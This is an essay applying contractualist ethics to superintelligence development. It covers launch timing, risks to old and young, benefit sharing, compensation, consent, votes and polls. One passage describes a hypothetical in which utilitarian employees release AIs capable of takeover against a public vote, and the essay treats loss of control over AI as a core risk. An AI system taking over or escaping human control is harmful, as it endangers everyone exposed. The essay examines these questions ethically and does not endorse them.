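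The choice is much easier if the alternative is a delay. Curran thinks each future person would gain only slightly from projects that bring progress forward by five years. Someone born in 2100 would hardly notice whether superintelligence had arrived in 2030 or 2040, since they would have the medicine it made possible either way. They would care far more about a ten-year delay that made a permanent dictatorship less likely. The people with a serious complaint about waiting are those already alive and those born soon enough to fall ill before a cure arrives.

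### Happy AI minds

Future people may not all be human, and some utilitarians think the best future would contain vast numbers of happy AIs. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacked this idea in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. What matters is the total amount of well-being, whether humans or machines have it.
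2. AIs might be able to feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, and there could be far more of them.
3. So a universe full of happy AIs would be better than any human future, and might be worth a risk of human extinction.

Hendrycks says that utilitarian views are common among influential people at AI companies. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. The figure is Critch's own estimate rather than a survey result. Hendrycks imagines a case in which the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarian employees think this would waste the future and decide to release AIs that could take over.

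*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses "super-beneficiaries", AIs that would turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than people do. Hendrycks objects to a compromise described in the paper, in which these AIs would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He compares this to living in a terrarium. But according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such a world would also produce far more resources, so both sides might accept the bargain. If total output grew more than 10,000-fold, 0.01% of it would be more than humanity has today. People could still object to having so little power over their own future, however rich they were.

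Many of the people Hendrycks has in mind would reject his description of them. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, though he thinks some would risk it if they had to choose. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of the essay among effective altruists, one commenter replied that the movement is "almost obsessively" worried about human extinction. A utilitarian might also doubt that AIs can be happy, or fear that they would suffer. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't try to maximise anyone's happiness, so even someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy machines would first have to learn how to control AIs' goals.

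Hendrycks also criticises the philosopher Matthew Adelstein for wanting to hand control to AIs that reflect on moral questions. Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, calls extinction a serious risk but expects the future to lose more value through moral mistakes. In his view, these include treating digital minds cruelly and failing to create as many happy lives as possible. He therefore shares some of the premises that worry Hendrycks, but he is not indifferent to human survival.

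Contractualists can reject the argument without denying that AIs could be happy. An AI that is never created has no complaint, for the same reason that never-born humans have none. A developer can't justify a risk to living people by citing the happiness of beings to whom it owes nothing yet. This reply is harder for a contractualist who accepts Beard and Kaczmarek's proposal, because if a human who might have lived happily has a claim to be created, it would be hard to deny one to an AI that would be equally happy.

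Even then, the number of AIs wouldn't settle the matter. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom fail to separate two reasons for giving AIs more: each AI would benefit more than a human does, and there would be many more AIs. If different individuals' complaints can't be added together, a little more pleasure for each of a trillion AIs can't justify the loss of a person's life, just as the football viewers' enjoyment can't justify leaving Jones in pain for an hour.

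A single AI with an enormous capacity for happiness is a harder case. If it existed and could understand and offer reasons, under contractualism people would owe it a justification, whatever it was made of. If losing its power supply would harm it more than death harms a human, its complaint would be the strongest in a one-by-one comparison. The best time to object is therefore before anyone builds it, because not creating it wrongs nobody, while switching it off later might. People can reasonably reject a principle that lets a company create a being whose claims will override their own.

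## What if some gain more and others risk more?

If AI killed everyone, an 80-year-old would lose fewer years than a 20-year-old, but she also has less time to wait for AI to cure her illnesses. An investor in an AI company may grow rich from a system that puts a translator out of work. So the same decision can improve one person's prospects and worsen another's, even when everyone shares one danger.

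A cost-benefit analyst's total doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose one policy gives each of 100 people an extra year of expected life. Another gives 60 of them two extra years each, leaves 39 as they were and takes 20 years from the last person. Both policies score 100 years. An ex ante contractualist would reject the second, because the person who loses 20 years has a complaint ten times as strong as that of anyone who would miss out on two years if it were rejected.

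Frick calls a case competitive at the ex ante stage when every option that improves some people's prospects worsens other people's. Endörfer describes the simplest version, in which one group gets all the benefits and another gets only the danger, like the Amish farmer under the flight path. Frick's example is the choice between rescuing a trapped miner and making the mine safer for his hundred colleagues. He thinks ex post contractualists would have to abandon the trapped man, since two of the others would die on average without the safety work. Rüger replies that the chance of at least two deaths is only about 60%, and that ex post contractualists can take this into account instead of treating the deaths as certain.

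### The old cannot wait

The timing of superintelligence is competitive in Frick's sense because a delay that helps the young can deprive the old of their only chance to benefit. Under the delay rule, waiting a year is better for someone if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than her chance of dying that year times the chance that a launch now would succeed.

Bostrom puts yearly mortality for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. The table rounds this up to 0.1% and uses a rough figure of 5% for an 80-year-old. The risk from launching now is 10%.

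| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Cut in risk that makes a year's delay worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.1% | 0.09 points, to 9.91% |
| Average person alive | 0.76% | 0.7 points, to 9.3% |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 4.5 points, to 5.5% |
| Patient with an even chance of surviving the year | 50% | 45 points, which is impossible |

Bostrom's fuller formula, which also counts the year spent waiting, lowers the 20-year-old's figure to about 0.02 points and barely changes the 80-year-old's.

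Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 8%. The 20-year-old's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 90% to almost 92%, while the 80-year-old's would fall to about 87%. If success would give both of them the same very long life, the 80-year-old loses more from the delay than the 20-year-old gains, so her complaint against waiting is stronger than his complaint against launching now. His would be stronger if the year's work cut the risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points.

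Comparing complaints one by one gives the most weight to whoever is closest to death. A patient might live just long enough to be treated if developers launched today, but die if they waited a month. If launching today carries a 49% risk of catastrophe, it gives him a 51% chance of a very long life. Waiting would raise a young person's chances by only 49 percentage points, even if the month's work removed the danger completely. The patient's complaint against waiting is therefore the strongest, and under this method developers would have to launch at once. The same is true at any risk below 50%, and on any day there will be patients like him.

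Hardly anyone would accept that. Scanlon's newer account avoids it by letting numbers count when the losses are similar. About five million people die in a month, but billions would face the 49% risk, and each of them stands to lose almost as much as the patient. John describes a conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Here the numbers differ so much, and the complaints so little, that saving the greater number should take priority.

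Another objection to launching today doesn't depend on numbers. Young people would also benefit from a launch, but they could get the same benefit more safely a month later. They would bear the *extra* risk of launching today only for the sake of people who cannot wait. The patient is then rather like White, who would gain more years from Grey's organ than Grey would lose but has no right to it. If a person's security against what others do to her matters in this way, an old person's claim to an early launch is weaker than it appears from comparing expected years. A delay could then be justified even if it cut the risk by less than 2.4 points.

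We know that the 20-year-old exists, even though we don't know whether the launch will kill him. This matters because a defender of speed might answer that the patient certainly exists, whereas the victims of a launch are only possible. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines that you must either fire a revolver at someone, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Both options are equally likely to kill somebody, but Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because you certainly owe the person in front of the gun a justification, while there may be nobody in the box to owe one to. Extinction risk is like the revolver in this respect, since the launch endangers someone who is certainly there to be owed a justification.

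If AI would bring only modest benefits, old and young people may disagree about whether to build it at all. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left, an 80-year-old has nine, and success would give each of them another 20. The break-even risk is 25% for the younger person and 69% for the older one. At a 40% risk, the younger person can expect to lose 12 years and the older one can expect to gain more than eight.

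### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would make the best launch date earlier. On this view, called prioritarianism, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from success. Those who are old or sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

Contractualists can give the worse off priority without adding up everyone's well-being. On the Competing Claims View, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much she can expect to gain and how badly off she is compared with others. *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off at the Expense of Others* describes this view before proposing an alternative.

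Bostrom argues that poor countries' younger populations don't give their people a reason to prefer a later launch, because poor people can still expect, on average, to die sooner. He says life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, and that the gap narrows but doesn't close when we compare how many years the people now alive have left.

It is less obvious whether an 80-year-old counts as badly off, since she has few years left but has already had 80. Bostrom thinks the years someone has already had should not weaken her claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic condition at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just because the child has lived less long.

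He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. He suggests that in rich countries, people around 80 do worst on that measure. Centenarians have already lived longer than most 80-year-olds probably will, and children will benefit from decades of medical progress. This measure also gives the old some priority.

The "full cup" view, by contrast, holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little, as if a life were a cup that can only hold so much. It differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which everyone deserves a normal lifespan, which could become 500 years if most people lived that long. If the full cup view is right, the old have few valuable years to gain or lose, while a launch that goes wrong would deprive the young of a full life. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be much later.

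He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with it. Extra years may seem unappealing now because old people are often ill, lonely and dependent on others. He sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70 if superintelligence restored people's health and kept their friends alive. Many old people want more life even now. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, who were less willing to give up time for better health than the people who would make decisions for them expected. Patients who were still alive a year later had become even less willing.

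This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a healthy year at 90 is worth little, but it leaves another reason to protect the young. Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live *without* superintelligence, whereas a failed launch would leave the 20-year-old with a total of 20 years. If developers wait and the older woman dies at 81, she will have lived about four times as long. A contractualist who gives priority to whoever would have the shortest life can therefore favour waiting and still agree with Bostrom about the value of old age.

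### Who would get the gains?

Bostrom's argument that priority favours speed also assumes that the benefits would reach the people who need them most. He mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might receive "disproportionate profits and glory", but he says these questions fall outside his paper. They are central for contractualists, because anyone who never received the benefits would be bearing the danger for other people's gain.

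In an example with invented figures, a farmworker in a poor country has 30 years left to live. If AI succeeds, it will produce a treatment that adds 20 years, but he has only a 10% chance of getting it, so he can expect 32 years. A 10% risk of catastrophe reduces that to 28.8, which is 1.2 fewer than without AI. An investor who also has 30 years left, but is certain to get the treatment, can expect 45 years after accounting for the same risk, a gain of 15. If there are ten farmworkers for every investor, the farmworkers lose 12 years in total for every 15 an investor gains, so the analyst approves.

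Contractualists can't reject the project merely because the farmworker loses. If the only choice is between building and not building, the investor's complaint about losing 15 years is much stronger than the farmworker's about losing 1.2. The farmworker could even fare worse when complaints are compared one by one than under cost-benefit analysis. With a thousand farmworkers for every investor, a cost-benefit analyst would oppose building, but the one-by-one comparison would still favor it.

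A third option is for developers to build the system and guarantee him the treatment. He could then expect 45 years too, and the investor could complain only about her share of the cost. Unless that cost were enormous, he could reasonably reject a principle that let developers build the system without the guarantee.

People who lose their work to AI may be harder to help, because they could be worse off even if everything goes well. Suppose a translator has 40 years left to live, and losing her profession would make each of those years only nine-tenths as good. She would need more than four extra years to break even if AI succeeded. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, she would need more than nine extra years. A promise of longer life might satisfy her, but so might a guaranteed income or a new career she found as rewarding.

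Investors may have more money at stake than she does, but their claim isn't proportionally stronger. Contractualists compare what the money does for each person, and a second fortune adds less to a person's life than the first. Patients who need the medicine have much more serious claims than investors do, so developers should not cite those patients to justify a larger profit than the work requires.

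### Nobody should expect to lose

In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) proposes that regulators permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect it to make them worse off. He contrasts this with maximising the net benefit to society, which American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required of federal agencies. His example is drilling for shale gas near his home. His land is too small for a gas company to want to pay for it, but the drilling could harm his health and his finances. His neighbours' gains could justify his loss under the presidents' approach, but not under his rule unless the company made up for it.

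Giving everyone who loses a simple veto would stop most modern industry. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that regulators consider whole sectors, such as transport, because someone who loses from one activity may gain from another. Morgan-Knapp answers that the Amish would probably still lose from transport as a whole. He would instead require companies to reduce the danger or share the benefits. A tax on air travel, for instance, could help pay for the Amish farmer's medical care or his children's school. A small benefit would be enough because the danger to him is tiny.

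Fried argues that any workable rule about risk must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. Morgan-Knapp thinks she overlooks cases in which regulators can identify the likely losers in advance and insist that those people also benefit.

To apply the rule to AI, we have to decide which alternative people must be no worse off than. No launch date is best for both the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old, so a rule that compared each date with every other would forbid them all. Morgan-Knapp compares permitting an activity with prohibiting it. By that comparison, a patient who dies while developers make a system safer is no worse off than if nobody had built it, but the farmworker without a guarantee is worse off. The rule can therefore forbid a launch, but nobody can use it to object to a delay. Satisfying the rule also doesn't settle whether a launch is justified,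 because a launch can be better for everyone than a ban and still much worse than waiting.

Morgan-Knapp considers the worry that his rule would push danger towards the poor, because a given sum improves a poor person's life more, so compensating them costs less. He replies that the poor could still expect to benefit overall, and that correcting past injustice is a task for the government as a whole rather than for each regulator. A developer cannot move the danger of extinction to a poor neighbourhood, but the rule would still let it offer poor countries the smallest benefit that left them expecting a net gain, and keep the rest. The people of those countries could object that richer people gain far more from a gamble in which everybody risks their life.

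### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Most people think that those who impose a danger should pay whoever it injures. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why. Suppose $500,000 would compensate Jeb, the Amish farmer, for losing his arm. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or they could pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing afterward. At a one-in-a-million risk, both schemes are worth 50 cents to Jeb before the accident. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, it would be worth more to him beforehand than the promise of $500,000 if he were injured. Someone who considers only prospects would then have to tell Jeb, after he lost his arm, that the dollar had already compensated him, which Endörfer calls callous.

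He considers several replies:

- *People would be afraid of having no cover.* The airlines could add a few cents for the fear, since people already live with many risks of this size.
- *People are averse to risk.* A large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would still tempt them. It might cost far more in total, but contractualists can't simply add up small costs that fall on different people.
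- *The airlines could pay both sums.* They could then offer to double the 50 cents if people gave up the insurance, and the problem would return.
- *Everyone has a duty to help Jeb once he is hurt.* Endörfer says that if this duty covers only a trip to the hospital, it is still callous. If it is worth $500,000, the ex post view would permit air travel too, so the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less.

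The last reply is better than Endörfer allows. Once Jeb is lying in his field, other people face a new decision about whether to help him. His loss is now certain, while each of them could cover a share of it for very little money. Frick's test requires people to justify each step when they take it, and these people could hardly justify refusing to help. Even if the two views then agree about injuries that money can make up for, that is no reason to doubt the ex ante view, and the two views would still disagree about deaths.

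Endörfer's argument applies to many of the lesser harms AI might cause. Suppose a system gives each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of a disabling injury, so that about 8,000 people can be expected to be injured. Sending everyone 50 cents would cost $4 billion, about the same as paying each victim $500,000. Paying the victims is plainly better, and a developer that handed out small cheques or free software should not be able to use them to settle later claims.

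Being able to compensate people doesn't always justify putting them at risk. In another of Endörfer's examples, someone loads five of a revolver's six chambers, fires at a stranger's legs and offers full compensation. Both kinds of contractualist would forbid this, because people can object to being treated that way as well as to the injury.

### Payment cannot wait

A legal scholar quoted in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* says money is an adequate remedy only if it can "replace the specific thing that was lost". Money cannot replace a life, though it can support the family of someone who has died. After extinction, there would be no family to compensate, no court to order payment and no company to pay, so a developer's advance promise to pay for any harm could not be kept in the case people fear most.

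This also weakens laws that make companies pay for damage. Morgan-Knapp favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't negligent. But he warns that the riskier an activity is, the more likely the company is to be unable to pay. Extinction is the extreme case, because liability gives a developer a reason to avoid only those accidents that leave someone alive to sue.

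Morgan-Knapp suggests that regulators could make companies buy bonds large enough to cover the worst case, and return whatever wasn't needed to compensate victims. That might work for a gas well. But if the worst case for AI is that everyone dies, even $500,000 per person would come to $4,000 trillion, more than thirty times what the world produces in a year, and nobody would be left to claim it.

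He notes that when people who gain nothing from an activity face almost instant death, they may have to receive the benefits before the danger begins. An AI developer could give them some benefits before a launch and guarantee them a share of the gains afterwards. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, guaranteed medicine could provide the few extra years of life that many people would need to break even, and company shares or a secure income could help those who lose their work.

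Benefits that arrive before the launch are worth having even if it goes wrong, but people would then have only a month to enjoy a payment made a month ahead. A share of the gains could be worth far more if people can rely on getting it. The farmworker breaks even with a one-in-six chance of receiving the treatment, so a promise with a 50% chance of being kept would leave him about six years better off in expectation than he would be without AI.

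Such promises may be hardest to enforce when they come due, because a company that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore any court. The people it endangers therefore have good reason to demand that it hand their share to an independent trustee before the launch.

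## Must the people exposed agree?

A company could guarantee the farmworker his treatment, and hand his share to an independent trustee, without ever asking whether he accepted the risk. A surgeon has to ask for a patient's consent even when the terms are excellent, so the farmworker may have a complaint however good the company's terms are.

### Three kinds of agreement

A patient gives *actual consent* when she tells the surgeon to go ahead. *Hypothetical acceptance*, as in Scanlon's test, concerns what people would have no good reason to refuse, whether or not anyone asks them. *Collective authorisation* is a decision that a political process makes on behalf of everyone, including those who opposed it.

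One of the three can be present without another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* mentions Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. Suppose a transfusion could only lengthen one such patient's life, and every other patient in the hospital would vote for it. If she understands what she is refusing, the doctors are still not allowed to give it to her. A man who can't otherwise feed his children might agree to work with a poisonous gas that his employer could cheaply filter. He has consented, yet he could reasonably reject a principle that lets employers make such offers. And when a town votes to add fluoride to its water, the residents who voted against it have not consented, though the council may have the authority to proceed.

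Contractualists don't have to approve of the forced transfusion. They judge principles, and people have strong reason to reject one that would let doctors treat competent adults against their will. People want to control what happens to their own bodies, even when others think they are choosing badly. So we can use the hypothetical test itself to determine when actual consent is needed. For AI, the question is whether people could reasonably reject every principle that lets a developer endanger them without asking.

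Some contractualists describe hypothetical acceptance as if it were a kind of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who follows a principle you couldn't reasonably reject is guided by one that you "authorised". This uses the word loosely, since the Witness authorised nothing. Wong discusses the same difficulty in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, which is about plans to alter the climate deliberately. If a policy is legitimate because its terms are fair, we can appeal to that fairness directly, and appealing to what people would have agreed to adds nothing. Scanlon could accept this, but even a developer that passed his test shouldn't tell people that they had agreed.

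### The case for asking each person

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge at least asks his passengers first. He points out that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

Most of us mind a danger much less when people choose it for themselves. In Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), a hermit with no family swims in a lake for pleasure, although he might drown. Knutsson finds this far less troubling than exposing someone to a danger they had no say in, especially when the person who decides also stands to gain. AI developers are in roughly the position of that person. They share the danger, but they also expect profits and fame that most of the people exposed will never have.

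Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks that risk analysts miss this because they treat a risk as a thing with a size. Risks "do not just 'exist'; they are taken, run, or imposed". He thinks this is partly why arguments about nuclear power have gone wrong, with one side insisting that the risk is small while the other objects to risking a calamity at all.

Asking people for their consent also protects them from others' mistakes about what matters to them. A developer can estimate how many years the woman with 40 years left would gain, but she knows better how much she wants them and how she feels about risking her life. Being able to refuse also protects her because the people who would otherwise decide for her have a financial interest in the answer.

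### A society of stalemates

If everyone had a right to refuse every danger, hardly anyone could do anything. You could stop me from driving through your town, as Hansson says, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, because the fumes might harm me. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". A project that needed the consent of all eight billion people would fail even if only one in a million refused, because that would still be 8,000 refusals.

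*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep such a right without this result. The first counts only risks above some threshold as violations, and the second lets people impose risks if they compensate for the infringement. The article finds serious practical problems with both, and argues that the right is untenable without a good account of where the threshold lies. The second is hardly worth considering for extinction, since nobody could pay compensation afterwards.

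The stalemate argument doesn't defeat a veto limited to a few enormous risks. If people could veto only projects with more than a 1% chance of killing everyone, they could still drive and heat their houses. But suppose that after years of safety work a launch still carried a 2% risk, that no further work would reduce it, and that the launch would cure most of the diseases that now kill people. One man who refused out of spite, or held out for a fortune, could keep the cure from everyone. People with those diseases could reasonably reject a rule that gave him that power. Contractualism gives everyone a veto of a sort, but they need a good reason to use it, whereas a patient can refuse surgery for a bad reason or none.

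In a passage that Häggström quotes, Hansson says that anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Even people who never use a chatbot cannot opt out of the risk that a company loses control of superintelligence.

Using a chatbot does not amount to consent either. Wong describes *implied* consent, which officials infer from what people do, such as their acceptance of another technology that seems about as dangerous. This requires someone to decide which risks are alike, and gives that person the power to consent for everyone else. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, adds that many people take up AI because they fear being left behind. A translator who uses AI to keep her clients has not thereby accepted a 10% risk of death.

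Hansson's own solution does without signatures. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when they may override it:

1. If it were enough for the total benefits to exceed the risk, your neighbours could endanger you for their own profit.
2. If the benefit had to be yours, you could stop every stranger's car, because the stranger's journey does nothing for you.
3. So people should be able to exchange risks. I may endanger you by driving if you may do the same to me, and one person may put up with fumes from a factory whose products another person uses.
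4. But a society could pass that test while a lower class of workers did all the dangerous jobs and ended up barely better off than they would have been on their own.

He therefore requires that a risk be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" refers to anyone exposed. Frontier AI currently falls well short of that. The farmworker is not permitted to endanger people in San Francisco in return, and nobody has guaranteed him a share of the gains.

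### From consent to a vote

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have halted the technical progress that made people rich. In his essay on Bostrom and Amodei, he calls universal consent "tantamount to a blanket prohibition, which even I might say is a bit much". So he gives up the medical model and asks instead for democratic consent from at least a solid majority of the world's people. He thinks developers would need this even if nobody would die, because success would upend people's jobs and transform every part of society.

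He complains that Bostrom's paper on timing "says not a word about consent", and that this suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". The charge of elitism seems unfair, because Bostrom says that working out what would be good for people gives nobody the right to decide for them. The omission still matters, because a developer could easily mistake Bostrom's result for permission. Even if the heart patient would be foolish to refuse the operation, Bostrom's calculation doesn't replace her consent or a vote.

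Häggström says that democratic consent would require both election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood that risk. Writing in August 2025, he thought the world had neither.

Understanding may be the harder of the two. The New York Times argued in September 2026 that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd replies that this leaves out the difficult part. She draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb and thought people could now make things whose effects they couldn't imagine. He called this the "Promethean gap". Someone can know that AI might kill everyone without it ever feeling real to them. People can picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud, but they hear about loss of control over AI in terms of probabilities and model behaviour.

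Wong asks how anyone could give informed consent when the scientists are deeply uncertain. One possible answer comes from medicine, where patients can agree to an experimental drug whose dangers nobody knows, as long as the doctors say so. Voters could likewise consent without an agreed probability of catastrophe, but they would need to see the developers' test results and the range of expert estimates, including those of staff who think their own company has no adequate plan.

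They would also need a real choice. Some critics of climate engineering worry that research creates an "institutional momentum" toward deployment. The same worry would apply to a vote on superintelligence held after companies had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars and built it. Hansson also objects that a consent procedure lets people accept or refuse a finished proposal but gives them no say in drawing up the alternatives. A ballot with only "build" and "ban" as options would leave out a slower programme, which many people might prefer to both.

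Patients can also change their minds, at least until they are anaesthetised. A vote to permit one model shouldn't cover its successors, for the same reason that Frick wants developers to justify each step when they take it. The case for asking again is especially strong before a step that nobody could reverse.

### Most of the people exposed live elsewhere

Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where several of the leading developers work, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out the other 96%. Wong uses the term "all-affected principle" for the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a set of course notes, applies this principle strictly to the climate, holding that it would be wrong for rich countries to change poor countries' climate without their consent, even if the change benefited them.

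No institution can hold a world election. Governments could vote on behalf of their citizens, but many don't answer to their citizens, and one vote per state would give a small island as much say as India. An assembly of people chosen by lot from every region could hear evidence for some months before voting, and become much better informed than the general public. But a few hundred people would be deciding for eight billion who hadn't chosen them, so their verdict would be better as advice to governments than as authorisation.

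Children make up nearly a third of humanity and have the most years to lose, but hardly any of them can vote. In a country with many old voters, a majority might prefer an early launch that is a bad gamble for most of the people too young to vote.

Wong reports a less demanding proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer. They think a decision about the climate is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights, even if nobody votes on it directly. This would be more practical than a referendum, but it still requires institutions that represent everyone. The condition about moral rights also implies that some things are not for a majority to decide.

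### Can a majority accept the risk for everyone?

Imagine that a town of 1,000 people votes by 900 to 100 to let a chemical works open. The works will lower everyone's taxes a little, and its fumes will give the hundred people who live downwind a 5% chance of death. The vote was honest and everyone knew the facts. A contractualist can argue that it makes no difference:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a danger if they could reasonably reject every principle that permits it.
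2. The people downwind could reasonably reject a principle that lets others risk their lives for slightly lower taxes.
3. Their neighbours' votes do not reduce the danger or increase what the people downwind stand to gain.
4. So the vote does not make it right to open the works.

This fits the rest of the theory. If the football viewers can't add up their lost minutes to outweigh Jones's pain, they shouldn't be able to outweigh it by voting.

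The reply is that people also have to live together while disagreeing about what is reasonable. Suppose the town must choose between two flood barriers. One protects the north slightly better and the other the south, and experts disagree about which is safer overall. Either choice will disappoint somebody, and no barrier could be built if every loser could reopen the question. If everyone has had a fair hearing and an equal vote, a southern resident who loses has less reason to reject the result than if the mayor alone had picked the northern barrier.

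In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine a related argument about who should choose the values that AI systems follow. The argument is that when reasonable people disagree and nobody can show which answer is correct, a political justification might serve instead. Steingrüber and Baum are cautious because supporters of this argument still have to show that a democratic process would make any resulting coercion legitimate.

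I think both sides are right about different cases. A fair vote can settle a choice among options that each person could be asked to live with, but it cannot make the chemical works one of them. A vote might properly decide between two AI launch dates when the old prefer one and the young the other, provided the risk is low and the farmworker's share is secure. It could not justify a launch at a 10% risk if another year's work would make it much safer with little loss to anyone.

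Unlike the town's 900 voters, who put the danger on other people, anyone who votes to build superintelligence also risks their own life. If 90% of a well-informed public would take the gamble, that is some evidence that it isn't crazy. It is weaker evidence that the gamble isn't crazy for people who have less to gain or who care more about what a catastrophe would destroy.

A majority's refusal may also be unreasonable. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to engineering the climate "is not absolute" and that others can override a refusal. A patient whom AI would save might say the same about a public that voted to forbid it. Her argument would be reasonable if the risk were one in a billion. But developers are badly placed to make it for her, because they would be using their own estimate of the danger to overrule the people they endanger.

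### What people say when pollsters ask

American opinion polls are the nearest thing to a public verdict so far. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points for the whole sample. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

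Someone worried about her job could also answer "too fast", so that answer may not reflect a concern about danger. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more relevant. In results published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at Quinnipiac, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

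Most respondents seem to want limits on AI development but not a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters in June, reports that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. Opinion looks more hostile to superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it. This result doesn't show whether they would also object to a government project.

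People can describe the same poll answers in very different ways. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it can be safe. It surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said developers should do so only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. A campaigner can say that 64% oppose building it now, while a developer can say that 70% did not choose "never". Only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development, from which the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't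 want a race to superintelligence". But some of that 95% may have had no opinion.

The polls are good evidence against any developer who claims to have the public's support already. They can't show that the public has refused the risk in the way a patient refuses surgery, because respondents answer in a few minutes without having studied the evidence, and their answers bind nobody. The surveys covered only people in the United States, and their published results don't show what risk people would accept for a given chance of a cure.

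We should also be careful about reading silence as acceptance, because people who think they can't stop something may not bother to object. In the Future of Life Institute's analysis of its survey, a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI, even though most wanted strong safeguards first. Voters may also see little point in using their vote to object. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main party to do a good job on AI, more than trusted either one.

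### Agreements that nobody exposed has voted on

A few existing arrangements give governments some say over frontier AI. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for companies to let the government see their top models up to 30 days before release. The framework is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that it works as a licensing system in practice. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to collective authorisation, because Americans elected the government that runs it. But they can hardly judge how the government uses this power, because officials would not disclose how the framework works, as The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

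The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety rules, but the commitments Reuters describes give the people exposed no say in whether they should have to accept the danger that remains.

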